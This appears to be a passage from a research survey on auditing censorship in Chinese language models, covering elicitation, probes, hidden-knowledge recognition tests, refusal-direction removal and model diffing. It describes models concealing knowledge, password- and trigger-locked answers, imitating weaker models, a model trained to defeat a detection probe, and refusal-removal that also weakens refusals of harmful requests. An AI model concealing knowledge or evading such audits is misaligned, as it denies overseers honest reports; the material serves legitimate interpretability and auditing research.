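Training on ordinary assistant conversations that didn't emphasize honesty also made the Qwen models more truthful. The benefit disappeared when the researchers had DeepSeek rewrite the answers to the same questions. They suggest that the original answers may have conveyed some non-Chinese values, or that further training by itself weakens the restriction.

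#### Why a failed method proves little

Some methods that had worked in earlier studies of models with hidden goals did badly here. When the researchers had the Qwen models continue the user's side of the conversation, the 32B model produced 54% of the facts and the 8B model produced 18%, less than they produced in response to ordinary questions. Someone who had tried only this method might have concluded that the 8B model lacked this knowledge. An auditor can conclude that knowledge is absent only after several different methods have failed on the sensitive subject and succeeded on neutral subjects of similar difficulty.

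Even with the best method, the 8B model's answers contradicted 20% of the facts more often than they stated them, and never mentioned 7%. The model might not know these facts, or it might have learned a false version of them. Retraining made the model say much more, but 37% of its replies still contradicted at least one fact, compared with 45% before.

The researchers applied two of the methods, text completion and earlier examples, to three much larger open models. DeepSeek's R1-0528 gave 26% of the facts in ordinary answers, 87% with text completion and 92% with examples. MiniMax-M2.5 rose from 41% to 92% with text completion and 87% with examples, and Qwen3.5-397B rose from 40% to 81% with text completion and 67% with examples. For R1 in particular, gaps in its training text can explain very little of what it leaves out.

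#### Recovered facts and invented ones

A model that no longer refuses may also make things up. Casademunt and colleagues published sample answers to a question about how Chinese authorities treated Liu Xiaobo's relatives after his Nobel Prize. In some of these, the 32B model called his wife Zhang Lili, Wang Jie, Zhao Weigui or Zhu Yu. In other answers, it gave her real name, Liu Xia. The answer that called her Wang Jie scored only 5 out of 100 for honesty, but it still mentioned eight facts on the list.

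The count of surfaced facts therefore measures how many listed facts the model got right, with no penalty for inventing things the list doesn't cover. Some of the facts are also easy to guess. A model that knows roughly how authoritarian governments treat dissidents could write that the family faced surveillance without having read about this family. The auditor can estimate how much guessing contributes by asking about an imaginary dissident with an invented prize. If the model tells an equally confident story of house arrest, similar statements about Liu Xia are weak evidence of knowledge. Her name and the date of her husband's detention would still be good evidence.

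### Asking the model to judge its own answer

A model that gives a false answer may still recognise it as false. To test this, Casademunt and colleagues took the Qwen models' ordinary answers, set aside the ambiguous ones, and used the fact list to label the rest truthful or untruthful. They then had each model evaluate its answers as if another model had written them. In a separate test, they asked the model directly after its answer whether it had said anything inaccurate or biased.

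| Judge | 32B: untruthful answers caught | 32B: truthful answers wrongly flagged | 8B: untruthful answers caught | 8B: truthful answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90% | 6% | 99% | 6% |
| The same model, told that another model wrote the answer | 81% | 8% | 96% | 29% |
| The same model, asked to confess | 78% | 27% | 21% | 52% |
| A probe on the model's activations | 86% | 43% | 69% | 3% |

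Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of untruthful answers a judge catches and the share of truthful answers it passes, so guessing scores 50%. The 32B model scored 86% when it judged the answer as someone else's work, not far below GPT-4.1-mini's 92%. The 8B model scored 34% when asked to confess, worse than guessing, because it admitted fault more often for truthful answers than for untruthful ones.

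The 8B model gave so few truthful answers that its percentages for them are imprecise. The figures in the table are consistent with a total of only 31 such answers.

A model that judges answers correctly may be withholding knowledge, but its correct judgments don't prove it. The models were asked whether an answer was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. A model could reject a paragraph about how China "has always resolutely safeguarded" the rights of its citizens because it sounds like a government statement, without knowing what happened to the people concerned. To separate tone from fact, the auditor can write test answers whose tone and accuracy don't match, such as a true statement in official language and a false accusation in the language of a human rights report. A model that knows the facts should accept the first and reject the second.

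### How a probe works

A probe looks for the same distinction in the activations, so the model doesn't have to express a judgement. Building one takes four steps.

The auditor first collects texts with a known label, for example true and false statements. The model then reads each text while the auditor's software saves the activations at one layer, one of the successive stages of calculation in the network. The result for each text is a list of several thousand numbers, x. Next, the software fits a weight for every number, w, and a constant, b, so that the score

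s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

is high for one label and low for the other. Logistic regression, a common way of fitting the weights, turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 0.8 gives 69%. Finally, the auditor tests the probe on texts that it has not seen, preferably about other subjects.

The last step is essential because a probe learns any difference that separates the two groups. If every true statement in the training set is about geography and every false one is about history, the probe may learn to detect history.

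A probe trained by Casademunt and colleagues shows how hard it is to know what a probe has learned. They trained it on 306 pairs, and both halves of each pair contained the same true sentence, such as one saying that the blue whale is the largest mammal. In one half, the sentence followed an instruction asking for accurate information, and in the other, an instruction asking for inaccurate information. Since the sentence was the same in both halves, the probe learned to detect the effect of the instruction.

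They tested the probe on other material using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false or deceptive text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The 32B model's AUROC was 0.79 on role-played deception but only 0.61 on a standard set of true and false answers. For the 8B model, it was 0.82 and 0.53. So the probe could recognise role-played deception but was poor at recognising false statements in general.

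On the censored answers, the probe nevertheless reached a balanced accuracy of 71% for the 32B model and 83% for the 8B model. Casademunt and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. The weak results on general statements suggest a narrower reading, that the probe detects something like the state of a model following an instruction to mislead. The false alarms also support a narrower reading. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary assistant answers, but it flagged 43% of the 32B model's truthful answers on the sensitive questions, probably in part because it reacts to the subject.

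#### Looking for features without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labelled examples, to represent a model's activations as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers describe each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. If a model had learned a fact about 1989 but its answer left it out, a feature related to that fact might still become active.

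Casademunt and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 65,000 features on 500 million tokens, mostly from web pages. They removed texts about sensitive Chinese subjects from the collection used to describe the features, because the descriptions could otherwise have supplied the answers. They then looked for features that were unusually active just before and during the opening words of an answer, giving more weight to those that are rarely active.

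A few features were suggestive. A question about how Falun Gong supporters organise abroad activated one for distributing leaflets, which they often do. But most features only reflected words already in the question. The researchers left the method out of their main comparison but did not rule out that it might work on future models.

### Recognising the right answer among decoys

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a test that psychologists use on suspects. The examiner presents the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and checks whether the suspect reacts more strongly to the true one, which only a guilty person would recognise. For a language model, the details are the options of a multiple-choice question, and the reaction is the model's activations at the end of each option.

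The method starts with questions that the model answers correctly when nothing gives it a reason to hide the answer. For each, it subtracts the average activations of the wrong options from those of the correct one. The average of these differences over all the questions is a direction, w, that points from "wrong option" towards "right option". For a new question, each option j gets the score

rⱼ = xⱼ · w,

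where xⱼ holds the activations for that option and the dot stands for multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The option with the highest score is the one the model recognises. If four options score 1.2, 3.4, 0.9 and 1.1 and the model chooses the first, it has picked an option that scores 2.2 below the one it recognises. A large gap of this kind suggests concealment.

Dingeto tried this on models that hid answers in several ways. On questions whose answers the models did not know, the method's accuracy was usually about 30%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

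| What the model had undergone | Right option recognised |
|---|---|
| Training to answer wrongly unless a trigger was present | 85% |
| Training to hide an ability behind a password | 93% |
| Training that disrupts harmful answers from inside | 90% |
| Training to imitate a weaker model | 63% |
| Unlearning, which aims to remove the knowledge | 39%, down from 85% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 0.85 to 0.93 for hidden knowledge, which leaves out the model trained to imitate a weaker one. That model scored 63% on the answers it concealed, still well above the 34% for unknown questions. The 39% after unlearning is close to the 35% for questions the model had never known. Unlearning also reduced recognition from 85% to between 36% and 38% in a Qwen model that other researchers had treated.

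Dingeto also tested whether the direction affects the model's answers. When he added it to the activations of a wrong option, the model chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions of the same kind. So the model uses something along this direction, although adding it usually didn't change the model's choice.

#### When the visible text does as well

A probe is useful only if it finds something that the model's visible behaviour doesn't already reveal. Dingeto describes a probe that scored 98.5% on questions with two options because it had learned to detect which option the model was about to give and choose the other. In a test where this strategy could not work, the probe did no better than guessing. The recognition method passed the same test.

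The recognition method did not always beat simpler detectors. For the model trained to answer wrongly without a trigger, it distinguished answers the model was concealing from answers it didn't know with an AUROC of 0.72. A detector that used only the model's outputs reached 0.65, and one that used only the text of the options reached 0.52. For the model whose harmful answers had been disrupted, the outputs alone did slightly better than the activations, 0.86 against 0.85. That model gave its wrong answers with low confidence, which was visible in its outputs. Combining outputs and activations raised the AUROC to 0.90.

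Dingeto also extended the method to open questions by using the model's own answers as the options. For a model trained to conceal, the method identified the right answer 74% of the time, but a version that used only the text, without the activations, reached 68%. The right answer to a factual question is often the one whose words fit the question best. Reporting only the 74% would make the activations look far more informative than they are. The wording of political answers gives even more clues, since official phrases are easy to spot, so a censorship probe needs a text-only baseline trained on the same examples.

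#### Using the method on censored subjects

Dingeto did not test political censorship. The models hid answers about general knowledge or dangerous science because they had been instructed or trained to do so for the experiment. A model whose developers trained it on thousands of political examples might differ in its internal processing as well as its answers.

The direction carries over between subjects, which is useful for an audit. A direction built from questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity picked out the right answer to general-knowledge questions 82% of the time, close to the result for a direction built from general-knowledge questions. An auditor could therefore build the direction from questions about neutral history, which isn't censored, and apply it to questions about 1989. One of the decoys should be the government's version of events.

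Suppose the auditor asks 40 such questions, the model chooses the official version almost every time, and the method picks the true option in 20. Random guessing among four options would get 20 or more right about 0.06% of the time. But if the method picks the true option 35% of the time on subjects the model has never heard of, perhaps because true options are worded more naturally, it would get 20 or more right by chance about 4% of the time. The auditor needs to measure that rate with obscure or invented events before interpreting the result.

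If recognition stays at the rate for unknown subjects, the facts may be missing, but the method can't show whether a developer erased them or the model never learned them. A developer who expects the test can also defeat it. Dingeto trained a model both to hide its answers and to suppress the recognition signal. The method then did no better than on questions whose answers the model didn't know, even though the model could still answer when given the trigger.

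The method might also consistently mark the government's version as correct. That would be evidence against the model simply withholding a different answer, since what it says would match its activations. It would not show whether the official account came from censored pretraining text or from later training. If the developer has published the base model, running the same 40 questions on it would help show which.

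## Finding the part of the network that withholds the answer

A probe can find a sensitive subject, or even a true answer, in a model's activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. The activations might encode that a question is about the killings of 1989 even if the model answers it like any other. To find out what causes a refusal, researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether the answer changes. The question, the prompt and the weights stay the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the altered activations.

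### Adding and removing a direction

The usual method starts with two sets of prompts. Set A might contain questions that the model refuses and set B similar questions that it answers. The researcher records the activations h(x) for each prompt x at one stage of the calculation and subtracts one average from the other:

d = (average of h(x) over A) − (average of h(x) over B).

The result, d, is a direction in activation space. It points from the typical answered question towards the typical refused one.

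Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average is (4, 5) for refused questions and (1, 1) for answered ones. Their difference d is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A new question with activations (5, 5) has a score along d of (5 × 3 + 5 × 4) / 5 = 7. Removing the direction changes (5, 5) to (0.8, −0.6), whose score is zero. The part of the activations at right angles to d stays the same.

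If removing d stops the refusals, the difference was part of their cause. Adding d to the activations for a harmless question tests whether the difference is enough to produce a refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety training in several languages, summarises the 2024 experiment by Arditi and colleagues that made the method popular. In that experiment, removing a single direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones.

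Casademunt and colleagues applied the idea to censored subjects. Removing a refusal direction was one of the methods that got their two Qwen3 models to state more true facts.

Like a probe, a direction picks up every difference between its two sets of prompts, so removing it may remove more than the tendency to refuse. The questions in B should therefore match those in A as closely as possible. Researchers also need to try removing unrelated directions, such as a random one or the difference between cheerful and gloomy texts. If this reduces refusals just as much, the model may be refusing less only because the intervention has disturbed it.

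### Refusing and skipping the reasoning

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, looked for directions behind two behaviours, one of which was refusal. To study refusal, they used harmful and harmless requests and eight ordinary chat models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and the Chinese company 01.AI. Adding the refusal direction to Llama 3.1 8B raised the average probability of refusing a harmless request from 1% to 93%. Steering the other way reduced refusals of harmful requests in all eight models. These tests included no political questions, so they show only that researchers can raise or lower a general tendency to refuse in these models.

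The second behaviour appeared in three models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5. These models normally write out their reasoning before they answer. Cyberey and Evans gave them 1,455 prompts that the Chinese Communist Party would probably find objectionable, along with 513 harmful and 500 harmless ones.

| Distilled model | Skipped reasoning, harmless prompts | Skipped reasoning, sensitive prompts | Refused, sensitive prompts | Skipped reasoning but did not refuse, sensitive prompts |
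|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 59.8% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| 7 billion | 2.4% | 75.3% | 32.4% | 43.8% |
| 32 billion | 1.6% | 74.8% | 43.6% | 33.2% |

The models skipped their reasoning on at most 5% of harmful prompts, so skipping it isn't a general reaction to risky requests. On sensitive prompts, they skipped it in at least 95% of refusals. They also skipped it before many answers that weren't refusals, and these answers often followed the Chinese government's position. Refusals were more common for prompts about historical events and criticism of leaders, while answers without reasoning were more common for questions that challenged China's sovereignty.

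The model probably learned to skip its reasoning step in DeepSeek's training, since Qwen2.5 has no separate reasoning step. The refusals could have come from either company. The percentages also depend on the prompts, some of which were included because an older Qwen model had refused them.

Naseh and colleagues got a very different result from DeepSeek's distilled models, which withheld fewer than 1% of answers and usually reasoned before refusing. The format of the requests may explain part of the gap. DeepSeek recommends a format that makes the model reason every time, whereas Cyberey and Evans let it skip that step. Cyberey and Evans's figures therefore describe what the model tends to do when reasoning is optional, and users of a program that follows DeepSeek's advice may see much less of this behavior.

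Cyberey and Evans then found a direction in the 7-billion-parameter model for skipping its reasoning. Skipping depends on a single token, so they could measure it more precisely than refusal, which requires judging the text of an answer. Adding the direction made the model skip its reasoning more often, and subtracting it made the model reason. With its reasoning restored, the model listed reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China, including government censorship. This is good evidence that it had been withholding the information.

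Their example about Taiwan is harder to interpret. As the researchers strengthened the intervention, the model moved from Beijing's position to calling the matter complex, and finally called Taiwan an independent nation. The strength of the intervention determined which answer came out, so the last one shouldn't be taken as the model's "real" view. The paper illustrates the effect with sample answers but doesn't measure how many of the new answers were accurate.

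### Recognising a subject is not censoring it

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (March 2026), Frank argues that many probing studies have measured the wrong thing. Frank trained probes on nine downloadable models from five developers, four of them Chinese, using 24 politically sensitive prompts and 24 controls. The probes separated the two groups perfectly at every stage tested. But probes trained to tell food from technology were also perfect, as were probes trained on the political prompts with randomly shuffled labels.

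A probe for Qwen3-8B has 4,096 weights and only 48 labels to match. Matching them means solving 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which is nearly always possible, whatever the labels are. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore no evidence of how the model treats politics.

A fairer test is to train the probe on five sensitive subjects and try it on a sixth. The probe scored between 94% and 100% on the eight models tested, while shuffled labels gave about 50%, the same as guessing. So the models represent something like "sensitive to the Chinese government" across subjects. Even on Phi-4-mini, from Microsoft, the probe scored 99%. It also worked on Yi-1.5-9B, from 01.AI, but that model refused none of the English questions and only 6% of the Chinese ones.

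What the models did with the subject varied far more. People coded 32 answers in Chinese from each of four models.

| Model | Developer | Propaganda | Accurate | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 94% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| R1 distilled, 7 billion parameters | DeepSeek | 78% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 0% | 88% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 9% | 34% | 59% | 0% |

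An answer could fall into more than one category. Two coders agreed well on refusals and propaganda but only modestly on evasion, so Phi's 59% evasion rate is the least certain of the high figures. It may be high partly because Phi is a small model and gives vague answers in Chinese.

Frank calls the learned step from recognising a subject to choosing a kind of response "routing", and concludes that it varies between developers much more than recognition does. The political direction found in Qwen3-8B was almost exactly at right angles to GLM's own, and using it on GLM reduced refusals only from five to four out of 48. An auditor therefore has to find the direction again for every model.

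### What happened when Frank removed the direction

Frank removed the political direction from four models and reports that three of them then gave mostly accurate answers, but the paper's counts support a weaker claim. In a sample of 32 answers from before the removal and 32 from after, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17, partly accurate ones rose from five to seven, and evasive ones fell from six to four. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. Nearly half of the answers were accurate to begin with, so there was limited censorship to remove.

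The number of refusals was also small. Frank reports that removing the political direction eliminated refusals in five models. As a check, he tested unrelated directions in the same models.

| Model | Questions | Refusals before | Largest change from an unrelated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | 6 | 3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 48 | 5 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48 | 3 | 4 |
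| R1 distilled, 7 billion parameters | 48 | 2 | 2 |

For Qwen3-8B, the political direction clearly had an effect that the unrelated ones did not. For Phi and the distilled R1, the most disruptive unrelated direction changed at least as many answers as there were refusals to eliminate. Frank counters that the unrelated directions had effects only at scattered stages of the calculation, while the political one worked at every stage.

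The direction's effect also depended heavily on the questions used to build it. A direction built from Tiananmen questions cut Qwen3-8B's refusals on that subject from about 100% to zero, while one built from questions on eight subjects only reduced refusals from 23.6% to about 18%.

Qwen3-8B was also the model that invented events. With the political direction removed, it stopped refusing, but it described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief opening to criticism under Mao. Of 96 such answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, and 1% were accurate. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed these errors.

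Frank's explanation is that Qwen3-8B stores its knowledge of what happened in Beijing along the same direction as the signal that the subject is sensitive, so removing one removes the other. Alternatively, the intervention may have been too strong. Every setting Frank describes for this model subtracted more than a question's whole score along the direction, which reversed the score's sign. However, removing a direction for harmful requests in the same series of tests produced no answers describing the wrong event, although 35% of the answers were still refusals.

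Other work on the same model suggests that the inventions are not inevitable. Casademunt and colleagues obtained more true facts from Qwen3-8B after removing a refusal direction built from different prompts. The invented events may be due more to Frank's direction than to how Qwen3-8B stores its knowledge.

#### From refusals to slanted answers

Frank also compared Qwen models of different ages on 16 questions in Chinese. Google's Gemini scored each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda). Qwen2.5-7B refused one question, Qwen3-8B refused four, and two Qwen3.5 models released in February 2026 refused none. The average score rose across these generations from 4.33 to 4.83 to 5. Frank concludes that slanted answers have replaced refusals as the main form of control.

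This fits Ozerov's finding that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse. But the comparison covers one family of small models, and Gemini is a strict judge. In another of Frank's tests, it marked 43 answers as evasive in the Party's favour, and a human coder agreed on only 14 of them. The trend also doesn't hold for every Chinese developer, since DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions in September 2026. In models that do rarely refuse, researchers who look only for a refusal direction will miss most of the censorship.

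### A trigger and its amplifiers

A direction describes a pattern in the activations but doesn't identify the components that produce it. In a follow-up paper from April, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) searched for those components. Most of the candidates were attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads.

Frank paired 120 sensitive prompts with 120 matched controls and compared the probability the model assigned to the control's ordinary answer after each prompt. He then swapped the activations of a single head between the two prompts in a pair. If the head matters, giving it the control's activations should make the ordinary answer more likely after the sensitive prompt, and the reverse swap should make that answer less likely after the control.

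One attention head in the middle of the network had the clearest effect in both swaps. The first swap closed 1.1% of the gap between the prompts, and the reverse swap had an effect equal to 0.3% of it. None of 10,000 random reshufflings of the data gave a result as large. Both effects are tiny, though, and Frank ran the swaps on only ten heads that earlier tests had singled out, so an untested head could have a stronger effect.

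Disabling this head weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads Frank examined. He therefore describes it as a trigger and the later heads as amplifiers, which strengthen the signal towards refusal. The trigger is easy to overlook because it adds less than 1% to the output directly. When Frank ranked all heads by direct contribution, it came 149th with one set of prompts and 292nd with a larger one.

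Frank found the same pattern, an early trigger followed by later amplifiers, in Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B, though at different places in the network. Disabling the trigger weakened three of five later heads in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B. In nine more models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, he identified only candidates. He didn't test whether disabling them weakened anything later, so these models don't yet confirm the pattern.

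The effect on actual answers was much less clear. Frank disabled different groups of heads in Phi-4-mini and, for each group, had people judge 33 answers to harmful requests.

| Heads disabled | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The trigger alone | 32 |
| Five heads at the trigger's stage | 30 |
| Seven heads at a later stage | 30 |
| Ten heads across several stages | 8 |
| Another group of 26 heads | 14 |

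Disabling the trigger alone made almost no difference, even though it weakened later components. Disabling ten attention heads spread across several stages had a large effect, larger than disabling a different group of 26. In Gemma, disabling a comparable group reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29.

The follow-up explains refusals, not slanted answers. Qwen3-8B refused only nine of 120 political questions on 15 subjects, and Tiananmen was the only subject it refused consistently. Frank treats the results on evasive and slanted answers as exploratory, because people checked the model judges only on whether an answer was a refusal. The clearest mechanism he has found therefore explains a form of censorship that he says has largely disappeared from newer Qwen models.

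Frank is the sole author of both papers and has released code and data for them. A search of the preprint server where they were published found no replication by another team, although one could have appeared elsewhere. *Minionese* describes a 2025 study in which Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. That finding supports the distinction between recognition and response, but it doesn't confirm the details of triggers and amplifiers.

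### Comparing the features of two models

The methods described so far start with a behaviour the researcher already suspects. Model diffing instead compares the internals of two models and lists what one has and the other lacks. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) adapted it for models with different designs in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*.

One method uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder, the network that breaks activations down into features. This version learns from two models at once and sorts the features into three groups: those shared by both models, those reserved for model A, and those reserved for model B. It reconstructs each model's activations using only the shared features and the ones reserved for that model. Anything important to only one model should then end up in that model's group. Without reserved groups, the network tends to match features that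 are not really the same.

The researchers trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as the models processed web pages and chats. One of the features reserved for Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened this feature and gave a more truthful answer when they suppressed it. Across 30 prompts, the effect was strong in Qwen and almost absent in Llama, according to ratings by an Anthropic model.

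Llama had its own feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it produced claims that the United States is superior to other countries. A feature for a national viewpoint doesn't prove censorship. Suppressing the American feature had no notable effect, whereas suppressing the Party feature brought back an answer the model had been refusing.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, reports that the Party feature appeared in all five training runs, while narrower features, such as ones for Taiwan and Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three. The account presents a similar feature in a DeepSeek model as confirmation that the method works across models. But that model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is Qwen3-8B with further training by DeepSeek, so it may have inherited the feature.

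Jiralerspong and Bricken's search was also not fully open-ended, because Rager and colleagues' work on R1 had led them to expect political features. They picked these out of thousands of candidates by reading automatic descriptions. Most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. They did not expect to find a feature that makes OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. Removing a refusal doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks, so when they suppressed this feature, the model attempted song lyrics but mostly invented them, much as Qwen3-8B invented events in Frank's test.

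Model diffing does not show whether a feature was trained in deliberately or learned from the training text. Comparing a base model with the finished assistant would help to distinguish the two, but Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can struggle with this kind of comparison.

### Side effects and small samples

An intervention may change more than the behaviour a researcher is studying. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) tried to reduce political refusals in Qwen models without weakening their refusals of harmful requests. They counted both outright refusals and stock answers that followed the government's line as political refusals. In an 80-billion-parameter model, political refusals fell from 92% to 24%, and the model still refused 99 of 100 harmful requests. But its score on difficult engineering questions fell from 77% to 68%.

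Two smaller models, each with 4 billion parameters, did worse. Their refusals of harmful requests fell from 99% to 55% and from 98% to 78%. García-Ferrero and colleagues think that small models represent all kinds of refusal in a similar way, so that an intervention on one kind affects the others.

Frank's results complicate this explanation. In Qwen3-8B, the political direction and the direction for harmful requests were nearly at right angles, which suggests two separate mechanisms. But removing the direction for harmful requests still weakened the political censorship. So an auditor can't tell from the angle between two directions whether changing one will affect the other.

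García-Ferrero and colleagues didn't check whether the new answers were true, so their figures can't show whether the larger model told users what happened or made something up, as Frank's Qwen did.

The number of prompts can change the conclusion. Frank first compared 46 models using eight prompts on Chinese subjects and eight parallel ones on Western subjects, so each answer shifted a model's result for that set by 12.5 percentage points. Frank then repeated the comparison with 32 of each, and the gap between the two kinds of prompt for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 shrank from 88 points to nine. Baidu's ERNIE appeared to censor Western subjects more, by 50 points, in the first test, but the larger test showed it censoring Chinese subjects more, by 74.

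The direction estimated for a concept can depend heavily on how many pairs of prompts are used. When Frank estimated the direction for harmful requests in Yi-1.5-9B from eight pairs, its similarity to the political direction was 0.83, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. With 120 pairs, the similarity was 0.06. He recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons, more than many studies use.

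### Why success does not reveal a single location

Making a model answer by removing one direction doesn't show that the censorship is located there, because several different interventions can have the same effect. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, built directions for eleven kinds of refusal, from hate speech to requests too vague to answer. Most pairs had a similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, and several were nearly at right angles. But adding any one of the directions raised the number of refusals in almost the same way, for harmful and harmless requests alike. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

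*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by searching for every direction that controls refusal. In each model tested, it found whole regions of such directions, which it calls cones, with up to five dimensions. With five basic directions b₁ to b₅, any combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ₅b₅

in which no λ is negative controls refusal too, provided it isn't so strong that the model breaks down. A researcher who finds one of these directions has found one way to influence refusal out of a great many.

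Switching off one component at a time can mislead. Suppose three components add 4, 3 and 3 to a total, and the model refuses whenever the total is above 8. The total is 10, so switching off any one of them leaves 6 or 7, and the model answers. Three researchers who each switched off a different component could each conclude that theirs was the source of the censorship. If the model instead refuses above 5, switching off any single component changes nothing, and each researcher could conclude that theirs plays no part. Switching off two would leave at most 4, and the model would answer. Frank's results from Phi-4-mini look more like this second case.

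An intervention may also act at a point that every refusal passes through, after the model has recognised the subject and settled on a response. Blocking that point brings back the answer but leaves the recognition intact, along with any other restriction the refusal was hiding, such as a trained slant. An auditor also can't determine from an intervention whether the model learned the restriction in pretraining or post-training.

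### Models that outsiders cannot open

All of these methods require reading the model's activations, and most also require changing them. Apps and ordinary APIs allow neither, so nobody outside Alibaba can try the methods on Qwen-Max, for example. Frank's comparison of 46 models used an API, so it could record only the answers. A developer could run the tests or let an outside auditor run them, but almost all the published evidence comes from models that anyone can download.

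The interventions described here were tested only on models with up to 80 billion parameters, whereas R1 has 671 billion. Results from a small model may not carry over to a large one from the same company. Frank compared four pairs of smaller and larger models from the same generation and found that the strongest single head had less effect in the larger model every time. If that pattern continues, the censorship in the largest models will be spread across more components and harder to trace.
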